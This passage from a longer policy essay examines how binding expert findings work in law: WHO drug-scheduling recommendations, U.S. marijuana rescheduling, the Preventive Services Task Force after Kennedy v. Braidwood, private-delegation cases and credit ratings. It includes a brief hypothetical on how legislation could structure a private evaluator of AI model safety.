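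A few days before the Commission met, GDPO judged that the lawyers' opinion had added to the confusion. By then China had changed its proposal to Schedule IV, the mildest list. On 13 March 2015 China withdrew that proposal too, and the Commission postponed its decision to gather more information (Scholten, 2015, *Ketamine secured for medical and veterinary use*). WHO's committee reviewed ketamine again that November and again recommended no control, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *WHO recommends not restricting ketamine*.

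So the governments never voted on whether WHO has a veto. The finding probably still mattered, because it gave doctors, vets and reluctant governments an official statement to unite behind, and China needed 36 votes. Scholten, who opposed the proposal, credited the outcome to the campaign against it. A body whose findings have uncertain legal force may still have considerable influence if the other side needs a large majority.

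### Cannabis

The Commission did vote on cannabis, mostly under the older treaty. WHO sent it eight recommendations in January 2019, and the governments spent nearly two years on them. In March 2020 they postponed the vote until December to clarify the consequences and WHO's reasoning (Commission on Narcotic Drugs, *2020 CND Decision 63-14*, 2020). More than 600 experts from over 100 countries attended online meetings that summer, according to the *Press Statement* (2020) from UNODC, the UN's drugs office.

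On 2 December 2020 the votes went as follows.

| WHO recommendation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
| Add THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Remove cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
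| Exempt preparations of cannabidiol (CBD) with no more than 0.2 percent THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |

The Commission followed none of the other recommendations. Several depended on the THC proposal, which was meant to bring the plant and its main ingredient under one treaty.

Schedule IV of the Single Convention lists drugs that governments regard as especially harmful and of little medical use. (Schedule IV of the 1971 treaty, by contrast, is the mildest.) Removing cannabis from the list withdrew that judgment but changed little else. According to UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances*, cannabis stayed in Schedule I and remained subject to all levels of control under the treaty. This was the only recommendation that passed, and it was among the least demanding. Under the 1971 treaty's voting rule, it would have failed by nine votes.

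Much of the opposition was organized in advance. According to WOLA, a human rights group, Russia had assembled a bloc against any change to the schedules that included 15 voting members of the Commission. If all 15 voted that way, they cast most of the 25 votes against the recommendation that passed. TASS's *UN rejects 5 out of 6 WHO recommendations on cannabis control* reports that Russia's envoy called WHO's recommendations doubtful and said its experts should coordinate more closely with the UN's drug control agencies. The 1961 treaty left him free to doubt them. If the determinative clause had applied, he would have had to base his case on something other than WHO's science, but other grounds would have been easy to find.

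The CBD vote was so lopsided that politics is unlikely to explain all of it. Cannabis Law Report's *And the result of the vote?* describes the proposal as ambiguously drafted and WHO's answers to governments' questions as adding to the confusion. WHO had written a legal exemption, which requires different expertise from pharmacology. The rule that the Commission may act only in accordance with WHO's recommendation prevents politicians from rewriting the scientific findings, but it also left the Commission little room to fix the wording and keep the idea.

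### The American clause

In the United States, the assessor and the deciding body belong to the same government. Section 811(b) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code requires the Attorney General to ask the health secretary for a scientific and medical evaluation before starting proceedings to control a drug or remove it from control. The secretary's recommendations bind the Attorney General on scientific and medical matters. If the secretary recommends against controlling a drug, the Attorney General cannot control it, but the secretary cannot force the Attorney General to schedule one. The secretary must reply "within a reasonable time", but the law has no default rule if the secretary fails to reply.

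The Attorney General, who usually delegates the job to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), must weigh eight factors. The health secretary fully evaluates five of them, including the drug's pharmacology, the risk to public health and the danger of dependence. The other three are the drug's potential for abuse, its history of abuse and the extent of that abuse. The secretary evaluates only the scientific and medical side of these three, because Congress saw abuse mainly as a police matter.

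In two 2021 rulemakings, the DEA maintained that the secretary's findings bound it on only those three factors. Under that reading, the DEA could have disagreed with the health department about pharmacology while having to accept its views on the science of drug abuse. The Department of Justice's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), a legal opinion for the Attorney General, rejected this reading and concluded that the findings bind the DEA on the science behind all eight factors.

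The DEA's reading fits a pattern that Marks (2025) describes in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*. He argues that the division of powers Congress set up in 1970 "has collapsed", and that law enforcement officials gradually took over decisions the statute reserves for health experts. His main example is marijuana.

### Who defines accepted medical use?

In 1970 Congress put marijuana in Schedule I, the strictest American list of controlled drugs. A drug can stay there only if it has no "currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States". Congress did not define the phrase. From 1992 the DEA recognized such a use only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug or the drug passed a five-part test. The test required known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, well-controlled studies proving that the drug works, acceptance by qualified experts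 and widely available evidence. Marijuana failed, and in 2001, 2011 and 2016 the DEA turned down petitions to move it out of Schedule I.

In 2022 President Biden asked for a review of how marijuana is scheduled. The health department wrote a new test, which required first that licensed practitioners have widespread experience of using the drug under state programs, and then that some credible scientific evidence support at least one of those uses. The department found that more than 30,000 practitioners in 43 jurisdictions could recommend marijuana to over six million registered patients. It also found credible support for treating pain, loss of appetite, and nausea and vomiting, although no professional medical organization recommended the drug and one recommended against it. In August 2023 the department recommended moving marijuana to Schedule III, whose drugs doctors may prescribe.

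The change of test probably affected the outcome more than any new discovery about the drug. The two departments disagreed about what "accepted" means. A researcher could agree with all of the health department's facts and still conclude that marijuana fails the DEA's test, because recommendations from thousands of doctors cannot replace a controlled trial.

In April 2024, the Justice Department's lawyers held that the DEA's test for accepted medical use was too narrow and that the health department's was sufficient. But they held that the health department's conclusion that marijuana has an accepted medical use did not bind the DEA. Deciding whether use is widespread enough to count as accepted means applying a legal standard, and counting the states that allow a drug takes no scientific expertise. Only the underlying scientific findings, such as the finding of credible evidence on pain,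 bound the DEA.

The health department had widened its test by relying on what doctors and state regulators do, but that is the less scientific half of the test, so widening it reduced how much of the result could be binding. Lawyers in the department that the clause restrains also drew the line between science and law, which is a little uncomfortable even though they mostly favored the health department on this occasion.

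Congress could have avoided much of this by defining "accepted medical use" itself or by stating which department should define it. A binding clause works best on terms whose meaning nobody disputes, and "accepted" was always likely to be disputed.

### How long a finding binds

The two departments also disagreed about how long the health department's findings are binding. The health department argued that they bind throughout the process. The DEA argued that they bind only at the beginning, and that once it has proposed a rule, it must consider whatever evidence people submit.

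The Justice Department's lawyers called this a close question and took a middle position, concluding that the findings bind the DEA until it formally proposes a rule. After that, the DEA must give them "significant deference" and may not reassess the science from scratch, but it can depart from them.

They based their reasoning on the hearing that the statute requires. The Attorney General must schedule drugs through a formal procedure in which outsiders may present evidence, including scientific evidence, and the final decision must take account of the whole record. If the health department's findings could not be questioned, the DEA would have to hear a pharmacologist's testimony and then ignore it. The WTO's Appellate Body faced a similar difficulty in India's case and defended the panel by saying that it had weighed the Fund's views against other evidence.

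But the statute makes the findings "binding" without setting a time limit, and the House committee that wrote the clause said it wanted the health secretary to make all the scientific and medical determinations. If a finding binds only until the hearing begins, it mostly governs whether the DEA opens a case. The opinion keeps some of the protection by barring a fresh assessment, but two honest officials could apply "significant deference" to the same record and reach opposite results.

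The DEA proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III in May 2024. The government scrapped the first hearing after it stalled and began another on 29 June 2026. By then the DEA had changed sides. It opened the hearing with testimony that marijuana has an accepted medical use, according to Reisman's *DEA Will Back Cannabis' Medical Utility In Historic Hearing* (2026). Mondaq's *Law And Politics* (2026) reported that all seven outside participants the DEA admitted opposed the move. The hearing lasted 11 days and produced a 2,533-page transcript, according to MJBizDaily's *Marijuana rescheduling decision nears as DEA publishes hearing transcript* (2026).

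The clause was meant to protect medical findings from a skeptical police agency. In 2026 the agency agreed with the findings, and the challenge came from anti-legalization campaigners and others whom the clause does not bind. The 2024 opinion left unclear how much their evidence can count against the health department's.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, then gave the opponents unexpected support by publishing a report that questioned the roles of the DEA and the FDA in scheduling. NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) reports that the judge, Derek Julius, refused to reopen the hearing for testimony on the report but let both sides file further briefs. The DEA replied that the gaps the auditors had found in the process did not undermine its proposal, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling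 Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). In mid-November the judge's recommendation was still pending, and the Attorney General will make the final decision.

### The way around

In April 2026, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche put state-licensed medical marijuana and FDA-approved marijuana products in Schedule III without waiting for that hearing, which was still being arranged. He relied on another part of section 811, which covers drugs that the United States must control under treaties in force in October 1970, including the Single Convention. For these drugs, the Attorney General may choose the schedule he considers most appropriate to carry out the treaty, "without regard to" the usual findings and procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) notes that Blanche chose the option closest to the health department's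 findings and described the choice as a matter of his own discretion.

The Attorney General adopted the health department's recommendation for part of the market, but was not required to consider it. A later Attorney General who took the same view of the power could move medical marijuana back to Schedule I without consulting the health department. The same route is open for the opioids and cocaine because the Single Convention also covers them, although the schedule must still satisfy the treaty. For some of the most heavily policed drugs in the country, the binding clause may therefore apply only when the Attorney General chooses the procedure that contains it.

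Congress was more careful with the 1971 treaty. When the Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes under that treaty, the health secretary's recommendation binds the American delegate. If the Commission adds a drug and the secretary disagrees, the secretary can have the State Department file the limited opt-out and request a review. In the meantime, the Attorney General must still apply at least the treaty's minimum controls.

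The health department's veto has other exceptions. In an emergency, the Attorney General can temporarily put a drug in Schedule I after more limited fact-finding, unless the FDA has approved it. Congress can also schedule a drug by statute without consulting anyone. The veto is therefore narrower than the wording of section 811(b) suggests. It is strongest for a new drug that no treaty covers and that poses no urgent danger. The Attorney General cannot permanently add such a drug over the health department's objection, which protects patients and researchers.

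Opponents of the April order have asked a federal appeals court in Washington to strike it down, arguing that Blanche used the treaty power to avoid the ordinary process, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Challenge And DEA Hearing* (2026) reports. The statute applies "if control is required" by a treaty, and marijuana was already under the strictest control available, so it is hard to see how a treaty required the government to loosen it. The government can answer that the same court and the Justice Department's lawyers have long read the power to cover any rescheduling of a drug under the Single Convention, including a move between schedules.

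In September the court declined to suspend the order while it considers the case. But a lawyer who hopes the order survives predicted in Mondaq's *Medical Marijuana In Schedule III Survives Its First Major Challenge* that the court will overturn the order if it finds that the challengers have a right to sue. In November an appeals court paused new DEA restrictions on medical marijuana companies seeking federal registration, Angell (2026) reported in *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*. None of the three lawsuits that led to the pause depended on marijuana's effects on users.

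## Health coverage in the United States: expert ratings and constitutional limits

In drug scheduling, health experts assess the science and another official decides how to act on it. American health insurance law mostly skips that separate decision. If the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of sixteen unpaid experts, gives a screening test or preventive medicine a high enough grade, most private insurers must pay its full cost. More than 150 million people with private insurance rely on this rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026).

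### How a grade becomes a duty

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force assesses whether a service would do more good than harm for people who have no symptoms. It reviews the evidence, publishes a draft, takes public comments and votes on a final grade. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), which tested the arrangement, explains the grades. The Task Force's manual describes how a D grade affects Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people.

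| Grade | Finding | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | High certainty of a substantial net benefit | Most private insurers must cover the service free of charge |
| B | At least moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit | The same |
| C | Little net benefit | Private insurers may charge for the service or leave it out |
| D | Moderate or high certainty of no net benefit | As for C, and Medicare may refuse to pay |
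| I | Too little evidence to tell | As for C |

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 made the panel's ratings binding on insurers. Under the U.S. Code's *Coverage of preventive health services*, insurers must cover, without copayments or deductibles, services that "have in effect a rating of 'A' or 'B'" in the panel's current recommendations. Congress did not list the services itself, so the duty changes when the panel changes a grade. More than 40 services qualify, including mammograms every other year from age 40, colon cancer screening from 45 and nicotine patches for adults trying to quit smoking. The health secretary must give insurers at least a year after a new rating before they have to cover the service. This delay, presumably meant to give insurers time to adjust, later helped the scheme survive a court challenge.

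A grade combines a measurement with a judgement. Suppose a test prevents two deaths among every 1,000 people screened and leads to unnecessary biopsies for 100 of them. Reviewers can check both numbers, but they must judge how bad an unnecessary biopsy is to decide whether the net benefit is moderate or small. That decision determines whether the test is free.

The panel's statute lists cost-effectiveness among the things it reviews, but by long-standing policy cost does not affect the grade, because an A or B triggers coverage. AcademyHealth, an association of health policy researchers, describes this policy in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). As a result, nobody weighs the effect on premiums before a service becomes free. Congress in effect decided in advance that any service with a moderate net benefit is worth buying, and voters can at least hold Congress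 responsible for that choice.

The 2010 act also tried to protect the Task Force by calling it "independent" and requiring that members and their recommendations be, "to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". Fifteen years later, the outcome of the constitutional case depended on those words having little legal force.

### Kennedy v. Braidwood

Braidwood Management runs a health and wellness center and insures about 70 employees. It wanted to exclude some drugs from its health plan and charge copays for other services. It and other objectors argued that the Task Force's members held office unlawfully. Braidwood also won a separate religious-freedom claim over HIV-prevention drugs, and the government did not appeal that ruling.

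The Constitution requires the President to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, the government's principal officers. Congress may let department heads appoint inferior officers, whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises. The Senate had not confirmed the Task Force's members. The head of a small research agency in the health department chose them until June 2023, when the health secretary took over and reappointed those already serving.

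Before 2010 the members were not officers, because they only gave advice. Both sides agreed in the Supreme Court that the power to bind insurers had made them officers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision* (2025), the government had argued in the trial court that the members were employees rather than officers and that the law made their ratings binding, much as a regulation can adopt a private organization's standards, but it dropped the argument on appeal. If that argument had succeeded, Congress could have given legal force to almost anyone's findings, regardless of who appointed them.

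The remaining dispute was about supervision. The government had to show that the secretary controlled a panel Congress had called independent, while the plaintiffs had to insist that the panel was independent in order to escape its ratings. A federal appeals court sided with the plaintiffs, reasoning that no one can both be free from political pressure and answer to a political appointee.

On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by 6 votes to 3. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on the secretary's powers to remove Task Force members and to review their ratings. An official who appoints someone can normally dismiss them at will, and Congress must use very clear language to change that. The majority found that the word "independent" was not clear enough. The secretary also supervises the Public Health Service, which the majority took to include the Task Force, so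 he can use the year's delay to stop a rating from taking effect. He can also lengthen the delay, or issue a regulation under which no rating counts until he approves it.

According to the majority, the secretary can combine the two powers by asking the panel to reconsider a rating he dislikes, replacing the members who refuse, and making the same request of their successors. He may not be able to order an A or B rating directly, but the majority thought he could sometimes get one this way.

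The majority read Congress's word "independent" mainly as a requirement that members not act for the universities, hospitals and professional associations they come from. Its fallback reading was that members might be free to form their recommendations without interference, provided that the secretary could still block the result.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, thought the majority had rewritten the law. The statute lets the research agency's director "convene" the panel. The majority read that as a power to appoint its members and held that a 1966 reorganization plan had transferred the power to the secretary. Thomas replied that "convene" means to call people together, and that Congress must say so expressly if it wants to avoid Senate confirmation. He also argued that Congress had made the panel answer directly to the President, probably because it trusted experts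 more than a health secretary to judge scientific evidence. Until the appeal, the government had treated the panel as independent of the department.

The dissent has the better reading of "independent", because the same sentence goes on to mention political pressure, which doesn't usually come from hospitals. But on the dissent's view, each of sixteen part-time volunteers would need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. Confirmation might have put them in a stronger position to resist a secretary, but it might also have left most of the seats empty.

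### What the secretary did with the power

The ruling kept the free services in place and confirmed how much control the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had over the panel. The department canceled the panel's July 2025 meeting. A government shutdown stopped the November meeting, and the department postponed the March 2026 meeting without explanation. By May 2026, half the panel's seats were empty.

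That month Kennedy removed the chair, John Wong, and the vice chair, Esa Davis. *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul* (Luhby, 2026) reported that his letters said he was acting "to avoid uncertainty that could jeopardize the validity of future Task Force actions". The letters did not say what the uncertainty was. According to HealthDay's *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders of Major U.S. Health Task Force* (2026), officials told the two that the previous administration had appointed them "prematurely" and invited them to reapply. Wong and another former chair, Michael Silverstein, said the administration had stopped the panel from publishing a recommendation that endorsed self-testing for cervical cancer.

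Kennedy called the panel "lackadaisical and negligent" and promised more frequent meetings, according to Becker's ASC's *What's going on with the USPSTF?* (2026). A group that campaigns against heart attacks had told him in January that the panel's recommendations lagged far behind current science. A panel that demands strong evidence will always look slow to people who are already convinced, and sometimes they will be right. But going twenty months without a meeting was unlikely to speed up the panel's work.

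On 17 September, HHS announced eight new members of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (*Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). Seventeen senators complained that the nomination period had shrunk from about a year to a month, and that the agency that runs the panel's evidence reviews had lost about 80 percent of its staff. Four of the eight received waivers that let them keep financial conflicts of interest, according to The Cancer Letter's *Four of eight new USPSTF members allowed to keep financial conflicts* (2026). AcademyHealth, citing documents obtained by the news site STAT, reported that all sixteen members now serve under some kind of conflict waiver, whereas the department used to ask candidates to divest.

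The waivers undercut the majority's reading of the statute. Kavanaugh read "independent" to mean free of undue outside influence and cited the panel's strict conflict-of-interest rules as a safeguard. If the secretary can waive those rules for everyone, members may have little independence from either outside interests or the secretary.

The new panel met on 19 and 20 November 2026. AcademyHealth thought members asked the right questions, including whether screening helps people who are not already at high risk. But some members said health officials had edited the cervical cancer recommendation and removed references to race and ethnicity. When they asked to send the text back for public comment, officials told them the changes were only editorial. Agency staff had also picked three outside experts to speak, without pairing their talks with an evidence review. All three disclosed advisory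 ties to drug companies.

Kennedy could do most of this without formally rejecting a rating. Services already rated A or B stay free while the panel is idle, so patients might not notice anything for years, but new services have to wait for a rating. An open override would have forced the secretary to name the service he was blocking, whereas canceling a meeting delays everything on the agenda without requiring him to take a position on any of it.

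### The vaccine committee

The same section of the Affordable Care Act requires insurers to cover vaccines recommended by a second panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. A regulation already provided that the panel's recommendations take effect only when the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts them. The Supreme Court cited that rule as an example of what the secretary could do with the Task Force.

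In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee and chose replacements. The new members weakened the committee's recommendations on COVID-19 shots and on the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, in Boston, blocked the January changes, suspended the committee's votes and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. His main ground was that the appointments probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to have a balanced membership (American Academy of Pediatrics, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments*, 2026). Murphy called some of the choices "distinctly unqualified". He also held that the CDC "cannot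 simply bypass" the committee when it alters the vaccine schedule, as quoted in a hostile commentary, *How a Gaggle of Vaccine Trade Groups Got a Federal Judge*.

The government appealed only the order against the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block them, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). By then the committee had canceled two meetings.

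The lawsuit protected the old vaccine recommendations but left no committee to make new ones. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration approved a new type of flu vaccine for adults over 50. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains that private insurers need not cover it because there is no committee to recommend it. People between 50 and 64 are the most exposed, because Medicare, which generally starts at 65, must cover flu vaccines by law. The statute has no default rule to fill the gap, such as treating a newly approved vaccine as recommended until the committee decides otherwise.

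Patients and doctors would find it harder to bring the same case for the Task Force. Congress exempted the panel from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so the act's balance requirement, which was Murphy's main ground, does not apply. The exemption probably looked helpful at the time because it spared the panel a good deal of paperwork.

### When Congress holds the power to dismiss

In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court upheld the panel because the secretary could dismiss its members. It had struck down the law in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) because Congress held the power to dismiss the assessor.

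The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a limit on the federal deficit that fell each year until 1991. The budget offices of the White House and Congress each estimated the coming deficit and the cuts needed to meet the limit. They sent their figures to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing office. The Comptroller General reviewed the figures and reported to the President, who had to order the cuts in the report without changing them.

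The President appoints the Comptroller General, but Congress can start a removal, by impeachment or by a joint resolution that cites a cause such as neglect of duty. Congress had never removed one, but the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher* that Congress cannot assign the job of carrying out a law to an official it can remove. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that such an official will fear and obey whoever can remove them. In *Braidwood*, the Court used the same reasoning to show that the Task Force obeys the secretary.

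The Court rejected the claim by the act's defenders that the Comptroller General was only doing arithmetic, because estimating a deficit requires judgement about the facts and the meaning of the law, and the estimate determined how much the government would spend. A legislature therefore cannot avoid the problem by calling a forecast a finding of fact.

Justice White argued in dissent that Congress's removal power posed little practical threat, since a joint resolution needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. He was probably right, but the majority's rule doesn't depend on how likely Congress is to use its power. In 1987 Congress fixed the constitutional problem by giving the final estimate to the White House budget office, whose director the President can dismiss. As a result, the President's own staff decided whether the President had to cut spending.

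### Private bodies

Private assessors raise a different problem, because they may not answer to anyone in government. The leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), concerned an act of Congress that let the producers of two-thirds of the nation's coal, together with more than half of its miners, set maximum hours for every mine. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rules could use them against competitors.

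Congress tried again with a law that let local boards of coal producers propose minimum prices. This time a federal commission was responsible for the final prices and could approve, reject or change the proposals. The Court upheld the law in 1940 in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*.

The Court applied that distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided on the same day and by the same margin as *Braidwood*. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit projects how much the fund will need each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses its projections to set the companies' rate. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the projections stand.

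Justice Kagan's majority opinion found the arrangement lawful because the FCC appoints the company's directors, approves its budget, writes the rules it must follow and can revise its projections. The appeals court had thought the FCC's approval was close to a formality. The test is whether the agency keeps authority over the result. *Braidwood* likewise does not require officials to use such authority often, since a supervisor "need not review every decision". A private finding can therefore take effect by default nearly every time, as long as someone in government has real power to stop it.

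The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 let a private nonprofit authority write national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the act, even one it thought was bad. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, struck down the arrangement, reasoning that an agency that cannot question a private body's policy choices does not supervise it. Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC power to change the rules.

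The appeals courts split over the amended law. The Sixth Circuit upheld it in 2023 and the Eighth in 2024. In July 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new arrangement for writing rules but rejected the one for enforcing them, because the authority could investigate trainers, issue subpoenas and impose penalties on its own, and the FTC could review a penalty only afterward. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuit decisions and told both courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. It had already declined to hear the challenge to the Sixth Circuit's ruling, which remained in place.

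### If a private AI evaluator had the last word

Suppose Congress barred companies from releasing any AI model that a licensed private evaluator found too dangerous, and gave no agency power to review the finding. Bills that would license private evaluators are already circulating, though licensing alone does not create this problem. The law would face a serious constitutional challenge under *Carter Coal*, especially if rival developers owned the evaluator or bought safety services from it. The law would be easier to defend if the evaluator had no stake in the industry, but *Sunshine Anthracite* and *Consumers' Research* both relied on an agency's power to change the result, which this law would not provide.

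Congress could fix this by sending the finding to an agency with power to accept, reject or change it within a set period, such as 14 days. If the agency did nothing, the finding would take effect. The evaluator's finding would still stand in most cases. The agency would have to act openly to rescue a model that had failed, and Congress could require it to publish its reasons. Limiting the agency's grounds for rejecting or changing a finding is riskier. If the agency could correct a miscounted test but had to accept the evaluator's view of what is too dangerous, it would be close to the FTC's position in 2022. Letting the evaluator investigate and fine developers without prior approval would also invite the Fifth Circuit's later objection.

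A law would be safer if it gave the evaluator less to decide. Congress or an agency could specify the test, the conditions and the failing score, leaving the evaluator to run the test and report the score. The evaluator would still have to judge whether it had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, so *Bowsher* gives some reason for keeping agency review.

Congress could instead use a government panel. If the panel's findings bound companies, its members would very likely be officers, and a department head could appoint them only if a Senate-confirmed official supervised their work. Congress could not reserve the power to remove them for itself. But the supervisor would not need the power to dismiss them at will. *Braidwood* cites patent judges, whose superiors need cause to remove them but who still count as inferior officers because the head of the patent office can review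 their decisions.

That design would suit an AI panel better than the Task Force's. A secretary who disliked a finding would have to overrule it under his own name and could not quietly replace the people who made it. The protection might not last, because the Supreme Court has been cutting back limits on removal since 2020. Congress would therefore be wise to also set rules on members' qualifications and conflicts of interest that outsiders can enforce in court. It would also need a rule for when the panel has no members or does not meet. If every model needs the panel's approval before release, a secretary can block all developers by canceling meetings. If a model needs approval only after an adverse finding, canceling meetings lets every model through.

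## Private assessors paid by those they assess: credit ratings, aircraft and pollution audits

The court cases on private assessors are mostly about whether an agency can overrule the assessor. Judges have looked less at who pays the assessor, although payment can affect a finding before any agency sees it. For decades, American bank rules relied on credit ratings that borrowers bought for their own bonds. Boeing's own employees certify much of its aircraft on the government's behalf. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hire the auditors who measure their pollution, and an experiment there tested the effect of having someone else hire them.

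### How a private opinion became a legal threshold

A credit rating is a firm's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Grades run from AAA down through "investment grade" to "speculative", or junk. In 1936 a federal bank regulator told banks to account for speculative bonds differently from investment-grade ones and left the classification to "recognized rating manuals", according to Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied the capital that brokers must hold to ratings from agencies it recognized. By 1997, American financial regulations referred to ratings more than 2,000 times.

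Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses first. Under American rules in force from 2002, a bank generally needed capital equal to 8 percent of its assets, weighted for risk. A mortgage security rated AAA counted at 20 percent of its value, and one rated BBB, the lowest investment grade, counted in full. A bank holding $100 million of these securities needed $1.6 million of capital if they were rated AAA and $8 million if they were rated BBB. On the scale of binding force, this was an automatic consequence, because no official had to agree with the rating before the bank could use it.

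### Shopping for a rating

The borrower that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it, and by 2006 such fees made up roughly 90 percent of the agencies' revenue. An issuer can approach several agencies, find out what rating each is likely to give and hire the most generous. This practice, called rating shopping, inflates ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves an AA, and each of three agencies has a 20 percent chance of rating it AAA by mistake. An issuer that must use one agency chosen at random has a 20 percent chance of getting an undeserved AAA. If it can see all three opinions and publish only the best, the chance is 49 percent, assuming the agencies err independently. An agency that keeps losing business this way also has a reason to relax its standards.

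Buyers normally provide some check on inflated ratings, since an investor who distrusts a rating can demand a higher interest rate. The capital rules weakened that check because a bank that bought an overrated security still got the lower capital requirement, so buyer and seller could both gain from a generous rating. Thomas McGuire, a Moody's executive, had warned in 1995 that once governments regulate by rating, issuers pay for "a license from a government" rather than for credibility with investors.

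Soroushian (2016), in *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation*, reviews evidence that he was right. After the SEC recognized a smaller agency, DBRS, in 2003, securities that DBRS had rated higher than its rivals had rose in value when the higher rating eased a regulatory requirement. After regulators cut the capital requirement for highly rated commercial-mortgage securities in 2002, agencies upgraded those securities much faster than comparable residential ones, whose requirement had stayed the same. The insurer AIG used its own high rating to sell credit protection, and reported selling $379 billion of it to financial institutions to give them "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation".

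### What the downgrades showed

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Banks cut each pool of loans into slices, called tranches. The lower tranches took the first losses, so the top tranches could be safe even if many homeowners defaulted. Rating agencies typically gave AAA ratings to 80 to 95 percent of a pool of subprime or similar loans.

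The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) counted 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. They also found signs that issuers had shopped for favorable ratings. Among securities built from pieces of other securities, tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, and their downgrades were more severe.

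But the 83 percent figure overstates how wrong the agencies were about who would get paid, because a downgraded security does not necessarily lose money. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* describes work by the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who followed privately issued mortgage securities through 2013. Total losses came to about 6.5 percent of the securities' pre-crisis value, and those rated AAA lost only 2.3 percent on average. Ospina and Uhlig doubt that bad ratings of these securities did much to cause the crisis. The ratings were still too high, since AAA is supposed to mean almost no losses, and the study leaves out the repackaged securities whose ratings fell most sharply.

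The use of ratings in rules and investment mandates made the downgrades more damaging than the losses alone would have been. When a security's rating falls, an owner bound by such a rule or mandate may have to sell it or raise capital, even if every payment arrives on time. The mass downgrades that began in July 2007 set off a wave of forced sales.

A Senate report blamed inaccurate credit ratings on both conflicts of interest and mathematical models built on inadequate data, as Kane (2020), an SEC official, recalled in a speech. An agency with no financial stake in its ratings could have used the same models and made many of the same mistakes.

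More competition among rating agencies does not seem to have helped much, and is at best an unreliable safeguard. Moody's and S&P long dominated the business, until a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial share. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew, the two older firms' ratings rose, followed market prices less closely and became worse at predicting default. One explanation is that a reputation for strictness is worth less when clients can easily go elsewhere. The finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) retested it, allowing for other factors that might explain both Fitch's growth and the higher ratings. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that the two older firms' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower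 after another agency, DBRS, did.

### Section 939A

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A required every federal agency to remove from its regulations "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and substitute its own standard. Three months later, an international body of financial regulators recommended removing such references only "wherever possible".

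Regulators replaced ratings in three main ways.

| Replacement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A definition | A bank may hold a bond if the issuer has "adequate capacity" to repay | The bank judges its own bond, subject to its supervisor's review |
| A formula | Capital for securitized loans depends partly on how many are at least 90 days overdue | The requirement rises only after borrowers miss payments |
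| A different outside assessor | Capital for foreign government debt depends on OECD country risk grades | The OECD says its grades measure something else |

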